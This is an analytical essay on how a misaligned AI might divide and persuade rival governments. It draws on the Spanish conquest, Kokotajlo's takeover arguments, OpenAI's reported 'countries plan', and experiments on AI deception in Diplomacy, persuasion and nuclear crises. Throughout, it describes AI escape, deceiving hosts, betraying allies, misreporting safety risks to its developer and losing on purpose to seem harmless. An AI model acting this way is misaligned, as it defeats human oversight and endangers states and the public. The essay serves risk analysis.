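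Tlaxcala had to keep reminding Spain of what Spain owed it. According to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, it asked the Crown for exemption from tribute and sent a painted history of its military help, part of which survives. Carballo says Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. The people of Huejotzingo, who had also fought for Cortés, became part of his private estates. When colonial administrators overtaxed them in 1529 and 1530, they went to court. World History Commons reports that in 1538 the king ordered the return of two-thirds of what the administrators had taken. By 1560, the town's council was petitioning the king again about massive demands for tribute, according to Macmillan's *Huejotzingo Petitions the Spanish King for Relief*.

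The allies had misjudged what sort of empire they were helping. According to Oxford University Press, a Mexican conqueror normally taxed the losers and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was beginning to rule its colonies directly. The Tlaxcalans also couldn't know how many more Spaniards would come, or what their diseases would do. Maxixcatzin, one of the two lords who had argued for the alliance, died of smallpox before the siege began. The Tlaxcalans probably had no way to discover that Cortés, who was acting against orders, couldn't commit the king to anything. An AI's promise could have the same weakness, because the copy that makes it may not control the other copies or whatever model replaces them.

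Even so, the Tlaxcalans may have chosen sensibly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alliance is worth 10 to them if the Spaniards keep their word and 2 if they don't, while carrying on alone, surrounded and short of goods, is worth 4. They should then accept if they think there is at least a 25% chance that the Spaniards will keep their word. A more comfortable state, for which carrying on alone is worth 8, should accept only if the chance is at least 75%. A government in a bad enough position could therefore ally with an AI that it thought would probably betray it.

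### Small forces and large empires

Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, draws a wider conclusion from this war and two other conquests. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush, and used him and later Inca leaders to govern. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men, and Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had succeeded by 1513. All three conquests depended heavily on local allies.

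Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons can explain all of this. In several battles, Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered the country if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known it much better than he did. He guesses that the Europeans' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained in earlier conquests. They knew when they could get away with breaking a promise, and their opponents often misjudged them.

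He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. If he is right, an AI might need only a moderate lead in technology and political skill. He imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers somehow end up ruling the winners. He calls the three cases suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI.

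Some readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox broke out in Tenochtitlan in October 1520 and killed the new emperor, who had reigned for 80 days. By one estimate, it killed 40% of the people in the area within a year. Barnett thought that a society that lost 90% of its people would hardly function any more. Kokotajlo replied that a tenth of the Aztecs would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that disease hadn't helped Afonso. But he conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the concession after reading three history books.

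The dates support him on the narrower question of alliances. Tlaxcala joined Cortés about a year before smallpox reached the capital, and it joined because of an old war with the Aztecs. The epidemic helps explain why the siege succeeded, but not why Tlaxcala joined.

It is harder to say how much disorder an outsider needs. The Incas were in the middle of a civil war when Pizarro arrived. The Aztecs weren't, but many of their subjects resented them. Kokotajlo argued that ordinary wars and rebellions produce people willing to side with an outsider, so an AI wouldn't have to wait for a plague. A critic thought that if these conquests required a society in disarray, people should worry more about whatever caused the disarray. Both points seem fair. Resentment of a stronger neighbour is common, and it was enough to get Cortés his first allies, but he might not have won without the epidemic.

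The British East India Company's rise in Bengal is a useful comparison because no epidemic helped the Company, and Bengal's merchants and officials had already dealt with it for about a century. In 1757, Robert Clive secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of Bengal's ruler. At the battle of Plassey, Mir Jafar held back his troops, and Clive won with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army many times larger. Mir Jafar became ruler and paid the Company enormous sums. Three years later, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, and by 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive needed only one powerful man who preferred the Company to his own ruler. An AI might likewise need the support of a general or a minister more than that of a government.

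Kokotajlo expected people to accuse him of picking convenient cases. He answers that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that he found Afonso only after predicting that a third case would exist. But he was looking for successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden, a port near the entrance to the Red Sea. Three famous victories can show that a small force sometimes wins this way, which is all Kokotajlo claims. Somebody would have to count the forgotten defeats as well to estimate how often it happens.

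Many historians would object to describing the war as a Spanish campaign against the Aztecs. Oxford University Press calls the siege a Mexican tragedy instead, and notes that most of the attackers were Aztec subjects. On this view, the Tlaxcalans had their own plan and were using the Spaniards to carry it out. That makes Cortés a weaker example of a few cunning people defeating an empire. But it strengthens the case that rivals will accept a dangerous ally, since tens of thousands of people chose to fight beside foreigners who had spent two years massacring and enslaving their neighbours.

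The Spaniards had quarrels that the Aztecs might have exploited. In the spring of 1520, Narváez landed with a larger army than Cortés's. Kokotajlo is astonished that men who were so busy fighting each other could conquer anything, and he wonders why no local ruler allied with one group of conquistadors against another. He attributes this partly to diplomatic skill but mostly to causes he doesn't identify. One may have been that local rulers had little time to choose a side, because Cortés captured Narváez in a night attack and took over his army about five weeks after Narváez landed. Humans who hoped to exploit a quarrel between AIs might have much less time.

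### Would modern governments know better?

Faster communication might not have helped the Aztecs win over Tlaxcala. Their envoys arrived in time and made a clear offer, but the Tlaxcalans had spent decades at war with the Aztecs and apparently trusted the Spaniards more. Today's leaders can speak to each other within minutes, and many have heard of Cortés. Even so, if the United States told Iran that an AI was dangerous, Iran might dismiss the warning for a similar reason.

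Knowing the history may help more. When American warships arrived in the 1850s, Japan's leaders knew that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War. They gave way on trade, bought and copied Western weapons, and kept their independence. Bengal is a less encouraging example, because Mir Jafar knew the East India Company well but expected to gain personally, and he may have cared more about the throne than about what the Company later did to Bengal.

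A government would also know more about a fugitive AI than the Tlaxcalans knew about Spain. Its experts could study how the model behaved before it escaped. They could also test its weapons designs, much as the Tlaxcalans tested the Spaniards in battle before joining them. But those tests wouldn't reveal the AI's goals, just as battle showed the Tlaxcalans only how well the Spaniards fought.

In other ways, an AI would have an easier task than Cortés. He travelled overland from town to town, with interpreters, and made one bargain at a time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 writes to dozens of governments in one day. Unlike Cortés's men, an AI can copy itself, so it can be running in a dozen countries as soon as they have the computers. It might also offer each country more than Cortés offered Tlaxcala, such as medicines and faster growth as well as victory over an enemy.

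Agent-4 reassures its hosts by telling them that they can switch it off. The Tlaxcalans had much the same power over Cortés and his men in the summer of 1520, but they didn't use it because they still wanted the Aztecs beaten. By the time the Aztecs had lost, more Spaniards were arriving and the chance had gone. A host state could easily make the same mistake by keeping the AI running until its rival was no longer dangerous, by which time it could no longer switch the AI off.

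A government's biggest advantage over the Tlaxcalans is that it has other suppliers. Only the Spanish could sell them horses, steel and gunpowder, but a country that is behind in AI can rent an American model or download a Chinese one.

### The "countries plan"

People have already considered having a company use AI to set governments against each other. In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit with a few dozen employees. Its leaders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and they needed a great deal of money. A 2026 New Yorker investigation describes one idea for raising the money, which insiders called the countries plan.

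PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises the magazine's account. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly responded that OpenAI could instead make money by playing world powers against each other, perhaps through a bidding war that included China and Russia. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company because not funding it becomes dangerous. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* adds that Hedley's impression of the reasoning was that it had worked for nuclear weapons.

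OpenAI calls this description ridiculous. It says people discussed, at a high level, how to encourage nations to cooperate, and that nobody took such a plan seriously. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that executives liked the plan and abandoned it only after employees talked about resigning.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal give a milder version in an article that To Vima republished. They also trace the idea to a presentation about international coordination. In their account, Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council to avoid destabilising the world order, and people at OpenAI discussed this only briefly. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason and considered leaving.

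The story had circulated since at least 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said several people had told him about a planned auction between the United States, China and Russia, as Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. In September 2026, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* cited The Atlantic for a similar account. These reports may rely on some of the same people, and both Clark and Amodei now work for a competitor. It seems safe to conclude that somebody at OpenAI proposed selling AGI to rival powers, but it is still in dispute how seriously the executives took the idea and whether they meant to divide those powers.

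In a bidding war, a country could win by paying when its rivals didn't. This resembles the earlier example with two states, where a large enough bonus for accepting alone made both accept. If all five nuclear powers on the Security Council were instead certain to get the same system, none could gain an advantage over the other four, and the sale might even calm them. But the other 188 members of the United Nations wouldn't get it, and each of the five would still be afraid to drop out. So a plan that one executive described as stabilising could look like blackmail to a colleague, and perhaps to most of the world.

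According to The New Yorker, the employees stopped the plan. A misaligned AI would have no employees who could threaten to resign, although some of its own copies might object.

Landymore also repeats the investigation's claim that, starting in 2017, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an enormous AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When they asked for his source, he reportedly said he had heard things. An official who looked into it concluded that it was a sales pitch. An AI that exaggerated a rival's progress might likewise fail to persuade a country with a good intelligence service, but many of the countries that are behind in AI don't have one that could check.

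### How much do governments want their own AI?

OpenAI abandoned the countries plan, so nobody learned what governments would have bid. Their spending since then is better evidence. The United Arab Emirates paid for the Falcon models and released a large one for anyone to download in 2023. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved a five-year AI programme costing over 100 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), partly to pay for computing power and Indian models. Both countries could already buy access to American models. Some of the money was surely for prestige and local industry, but governments also wanted systems that no foreign company could switch off.

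These sums are small compared with what frontier AI companies spend. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year that ended in June 2025, 64 times the cost of India's programme. A government that wants a frontier model under its own control usually can't afford to train one, so it may settle for less control. In May 2025, the Emirati company G42 announced that it would build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, although the country already had its own Falcon models.

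An escaped AI could offer these governments a frontier model that runs on their own computers and that Washington can't turn off, which they have been unable to buy. That should make its offer very tempting, but a government that pays this much for control has a strong reason to be wary of an AI with its own goals. India's spending shows that it doesn't want to depend on foreigners, but India might not want to depend on Agent-4 either.

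The government's decision would depend heavily on how it judged its alternatives. In the calculation for Tlaxcala, carrying on alone was worth 4, and a 25% chance that the ally was honest was enough to justify an alliance. If a good open-weight model raised the value of carrying on alone to 6, the government would need a 50% chance. A dependable share of American or Chinese computing power might raise the value to 8 and the required chance to 75%. These alternatives would lose most of their value if officials came to believe that a lead of a few months would decide the next war.

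## How well AI systems persuade and negotiate among several parties

A government with a good open-weight model needs an AI's help less, so an AI trying to get that government to host it would have to be more persuasive. It would also have to bargain with the government's rivals without letting any party learn too much about what it had told the others. Researchers have mostly tested these skills separately, and the main exception is a board game.

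### Why researchers use Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players run the great powers of Europe in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the project page of a contest between AI models, explains the rules. Players exchange private messages, write their orders in secret, and then see everyone's orders at once. Each unit has a strength of 1, and another unit can add 1 by supporting it. The game involves no luck, so a player who attacks an equal opponent usually needs another player's support. The first player to hold 18 centres wins.

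Players therefore promise each other support, but no rule makes them keep their promises. Suppose France offers to help Germany against England, and also warns England that Germany is about to attack. If England and Germany then fight, both leave other borders unguarded, and France can take centres from either. If they show each other France's messages instead, they may both attack France.

Players in the game can't offer each other new weapons or medicines, which are part of what would make an AI's offer to a government attractive. Players also expect from the start that others will lie to them, perhaps more than a government would.

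### CICERO

In 2022, Meta announced CICERO, the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation, at the level of good human players. A planning program predicted what everyone would do and chose CICERO's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and, according to Courthouse News, finished in the top 10%. The other players apparently didn't realise they were playing against an AI.

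Meta wrote that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", as quoted in the online essay *We need to talk about Cicero*. Meta had a practical reason to want CICERO to be honest. Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* explains that strong players lie less than beginners because lasting alliances let them plan further ahead.

MIT researcher Peter Park told Courthouse News that he and several colleagues had found many examples of systematic deception in Meta's data on its AI CICERO. In one, CICERO was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England there, and went back to Germany ready to attack. Noam Brown, who worked on CICERO, conceded in Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the team had filtered out only the most extreme deception, and that CICERO sometimes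 withheld information for strategic reasons.

Part of the dispute may be about what counts as a lie, because CICERO could send a message that matched its plan and then change the plan. The North Sea promise would still be a lie if Park has read it correctly. The promise is a small example of an AI playing two humans against each other.

CICERO's talking probably had little to do with its success, however. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games between CICERO and humans. CICERO consistently outplayed the humans but had trouble deceiving and persuading them. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an account of the same research, adds that people lied to CICERO more once they recognised it as an AI. Governments might also lie more to a fugitive AI that wrote to them openly, and the AI would then be unsure which of its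 hosts meant to cheat it.

### Models that break promises

By 2025, general-purpose models could play Diplomacy without special training. The media company Every entered 18 of them in a contest, with seven playing in each game. The models differed sharply in how willing they were to betray an ally. *AI Diplomacy*, the makers' announcement on Product Hunt, reports that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and told different players different stories.

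*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured betrayal more systematically in four other models. Over eight games per model, an AI judge checked whether each promise matched the orders that followed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 broke 51%. All four models mostly kept promises to stay neutral but broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's unit.

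Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. Models often gave invalid orders, and smaller models had particular trouble with support orders. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise whatever the reason, so these rates overstate how often the models set out to deceive.

Another experiment resembled an attempt to break up a common front. A model played Turkey, which all six other powers considered an enemy, and had one round of messages to improve relations. Mistral Small, a fairly small open-weight model, played the other six. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved little. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator command 31%.

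If each of the six powers had an independent 11% chance of softening, at least one would soften in about half of the attempts, and an AI trying to divide them may need only one. But Duffy and colleagues counted any improvement as a success, even from "enemy" to "unfriendly", which is far from changing sides. Officials would also dismiss a fake administrator's command. Their AI advisers might not, so an AI might find it easier to mislead a government through its software than through its staff.

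Duffy and colleagues also found that being good at diplomacy may have a disadvantage. Players usually made enemies as their armies grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with the others. When players couldn't send messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead was only 0.65, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. This is hard to reconcile with its reputation for backstabbing, and suggests that a few memorable games are a poor guide to how a model usually behaves.

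### Persuading one person at a time

Much stronger evidence exists about how well AIs persuade people in private conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

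The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and researched them in advance. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AIs moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AIs' lead (points) |
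|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't reliably make them more persuasive. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AIs' average.

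The AIs' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AIs to human length and speed, the AIs only tied with the coached debaters. Under these limits, the AIs made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

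An AI's speed would help it less against a head of state, because governments can take days to answer an important letter and officials can check its claims in the meantime. Speed would help more if the AI approached thousands of officers and junior officials at once, with each of them dealing with it alone.

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

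These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to nothing measurable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A brief change of mind might be enough for an AI that needed one irreversible decision, such as an engineer handing over a password. But an AI hosted by a state would need that state to keep running it for months, while ministers have second thoughts and their opponents argue against it.

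### Persuasion that people don't notice

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, misaligned AIs turn foreign opinion against the United States partly through chatbots that people use for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a method like this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

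The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect may have been smaller partly because people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. An AI that could also steer conversations towards its topic might change opinions more, though users would be more likely to notice.

Open persuasion puts people on their guard. In the experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that an AI intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues. A government that received a letter from an AI that had escaped human control would already know that the AI was trying to persuade it.

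Outside experiments, AIs have also had trouble getting people to listen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters texted.

Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. This is weaker evidence about how well AI persuades, because those candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements, and an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections.

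Tadepalli concludes that AIs can win a debate but can't make people join one. Voters ignore chatbots because chatbots have nothing to offer them. But a government that is behind in AI might read an offer of weapons designs carefully, so an AI with something to trade could get the kind of long, attentive conversation in which AIs persuade best.

### Models in a crisis between states

An AI that advised a government could also affect its disputes without persuading it to change sides. Early experiments suggested that models make crises worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Newer models still often escalate.

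In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or displays of force. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. The models could also make eight kinds of concession, from a minor gesture to surrender, but they never made any.

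Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose its real action, which could be different. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the crisis had become nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced, and Payne thinks it had built up trust deliberately. This pattern would be useful to an AI trying to play humans against each other, since it could keep small promises to a government until the government relied on it for something important.

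GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply, sometimes at the last moment, and won 75%. Somebody who had watched only the first kind of game would have badly misjudged it. An AI that expected its developer to shut it down soon would also face a deadline.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a simpler game to study what makes conflict more likely. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking counted as defecting. Four models played 80 games under each set of rules.

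| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know when the game will end | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Chupilkin suggests that a third player makes the others more afraid of being attacked. But the share of games with attacks would rise even without this fear, because one more player could attack. If two players with the same independent chance of attacking keep the peace 35% of the time, three such players would keep it about 21% of the time. Attacks would then occur in 79% of games, which is close to the actual figure, though the calculation is rough because some models were much more aggressive than others. As in Cason and Mui's experiment, messages reduced conflict even though they were not binding.

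In these games, each model ran a state itself. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eight models as advisers to real countries in 76 invented nuclear crises. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be reasonable, so the figures don't show whether following the advice would have made a crisis worse.

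The models can also be coercive in disputes between allies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested them on a dispute over Greenland. When the scenario presented an American acquisition as realistic, every model became more coercive, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least aggressive. Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, justified its pressure in legal and institutional terms, so a monitor that checked only for lies could easily have missed it.

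Most of these simulations did not compare the models directly with people, so it is hard to say whether governments would have done better without the models. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. But in all of these simulations, the models played or advised the state researchers assigned them, and none was trying to make two states fight for its own benefit.

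### When rivals can compare notes

None of the 2026 experiments had one AI bargain with several rival humans who could talk to each other. CICERO's opponents could talk to each other, but they didn't know they were playing against an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues studied strangers who each talked alone with a persuader, and note that experienced negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than the people they tested. It is equally uncertain how easily an AI could persuade experienced negotiators or politicians. The volunteers had no advisers, and little depended on their answers.

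Lying is much riskier when there are several listeners. Suppose an AI tells a different story to each of 12 governments, and each pair of governments has an independent 5% chance of comparing what they heard. With only two governments, the AI would have a 95% chance of avoiding detection. Twelve governments form 66 pairs, so its chance would fall to about 3%. The AI could reduce the risk by lying only to governments that never speak to each other. It would probably also be better than a human diplomat at remembering what it had told whom.

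Rival states would find it hard to detect scheming by comparing the advice an AI gives them, because models contradict themselves even without a plan. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the crisis prompts. If two rival host states received conflicting advice, the AI might be scheming, or it might only be inconsistent. To tell the difference, the two governments would have to run a long experiment together, asking the AI the same questions many times and looking for a consistent slant.

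Expert staff could help a leader resist AI persuasion because they would know the subject and have time to check claims, but they might not protect the leader completely. In the British experiments, the AIs outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. An AI could also try to win over one adviser, who would then argue its case as a trusted colleague.

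### Ability and inclination

Most of these experiments show what AIs can do when asked. Hackenburg's AIs argued for policies because researchers told them to, and the covert chatbot followed its designers' instructions. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. An AI that argued well but often got its facts wrong could mislead people without intending to.

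The Diplomacy games give more evidence about inclination, since the players could choose whether to betray each other. Claude Opus 4 refused, which shows that it was unwilling in that setting, but not that it would have been bad at betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4, a related model from the same developer, readily deceived its opponents in Payne's nuclear games. Both the model and the game differed, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

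Instructions can also change how capable a model seems. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to demand aggressive play, the small model Devstral won nine games out of ten instead of three. A test with cautious instructions could therefore badly underestimate how well a model could do if it tried to win. A misaligned AI might even lose on purpose to appear harmless. Developers could guard against this by training a copy of the model to win and measuring how well that copy plays against people who are allowed to share information with each other.

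## Whether rival governments and companies can act together

People need some trust in each other to compare what an AI has told them, and rivals often lack it. Some researchers think this distrust could cause humans to lose control of AI even if no AI tried to exploit it.

### Losing control without a plot

Developers in a race hurry because each expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo compares safety work to seat belts. A car maker that spends nothing on safety can't make a safe car, and he thinks a developer that goes as fast as possible can't make an aligned superintelligence. In August 2026, he told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States insists on keeping a lead, it has less than six months for extra caution, but Kokotajlo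 expects alignment to take more than a year.

Suppose two equally good developers each decide whether to test their next model fully or skip most of the tests. Suppose also, using invented figures, that being first is worth 10 and that coming second or causing a disaster is worth 0.

| What a developer does | Its chance of being first | Chance of disaster | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, and so does its rival | 50% | 5% | 4.75 |
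| Tests, but its rival doesn't | 10% | 15% | 0.85 |
| Skips tests, but its rival doesn't | 90% | 15% | 7.65 |
| Skips tests, and so does its rival | 50% | 30% | 3.5 |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them, which leaves both worse off than if they had both run the tests and makes a disaster six times as likely.

The result changes if a disaster is much worse than losing. If a disaster scores −40, a developer with a careful rival averages 2.75 if it tests and 1.65 if it doesn't, and testing is also better against a hasty rival. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the AI researcher Richard Ngo has criticised the AI Futures Project on similar grounds. Ngo thinks the group's talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful story, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right, but the group had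 wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believe.

### Disunity in the face of a shared threat

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why people who face the same threat so often fail to unite. In their model, one movement wants AI to help human workers and the other wants AI to replace them. Each movement has one or more parts, which fight a series of battles along a line. Each battle moves the front one place, and the war ends when the front reaches either end.

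If the human movement has m parts, its opponents have n parts, and the opponents are s times as strong in total, the movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n). Splitting into more parts makes each part of the movement weaker, but lets the movement lose more battles before it loses the war. The table applies the model to opponents split into two parts.

| Parts in the human movement | Chance of winning if opponents are twice as strong | Chance of winning if opponents are half as strong |
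|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 76% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 6% | 67% |

Park and Tegmark prove that when a threat is strong enough, every split in a movement lowers its chance of winning, so complete unity is best. Against weak opponents, a movement split in two does slightly better than a united one.

In the model, each member also has to give something up to join a larger coalition. The coalition forms only if every member agrees, so a divider has to keep only one out. If uniting would raise the chance of winning from 20% to 33%, a member should join as long as it gives up less than about 13% of what victory is worth to it. A member that cares half as much about the future will give up only half as much. A member that wrongly believes the opponents are weak won't join even if it has to give up nothing, because it would think that uniting lowers the chance of winning from 80% to 76%.

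Park and Tegmark's main example is digital artists. In 2022, some wanted to fight image generators immediately, while others thought the danger was exaggerated and waited. Within a year, the generators had improved so much that many artists lost their income. Park and Tegmark blame this partly on industry leaders who play down future harms. In this account, people who profit from AI cause the division. The historical evidence consists of selected examples that Park and Tegmark call preliminary.

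### What players do in a simulated race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players run governments, such as the United States and China, or companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build AI that could transform the world.

In the games, companies generally told governments that they took safety seriously, but often neglected it internally. Players usually formed blocs by nationality. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and when one bloc was about to lose, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Companies rarely cooperated unless a government stepped in, for instance by nationalising them. Players often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down, and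 the theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals.

These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games. The players had also come to play a game about an AI race, so they may have raced more readily than real officials would.

If governments already steal from each other and cheat on agreements, a scheming AI could benefit while doing very little. It could find a real betrayal, rather than invent one, and reveal it the day before a treaty signing.

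A misaligned AI could also speed up a race by misleading its own developer. In the earlier example, a developer that valued a disaster at −40 preferred to run the tests. Suppose the AI helps with safety research and reports that skipping them would raise the risk of disaster to only 10%, when the true figure is 15%. Skipping the tests would then seem to be worth 4.1 instead of 1.65, so the developer would skip them. Its rivals would see an ordinary company neglecting safety and might do the same.

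### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes both steps, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives a matching account from the Chinese side.

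Neither government has explained much about the channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Even a vague channel for communication between rival governments could help against a forgery. If Washington received documents suggesting that China was about to hand its missiles to a misaligned AI, officials could at least ask Beijing about them. Nonbinding messages reduced attacks in Cason and Mui's experiment. But an AI inside either government's networks might impersonate one of the parties, so officials would need a way to confirm who they were talking to.

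Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

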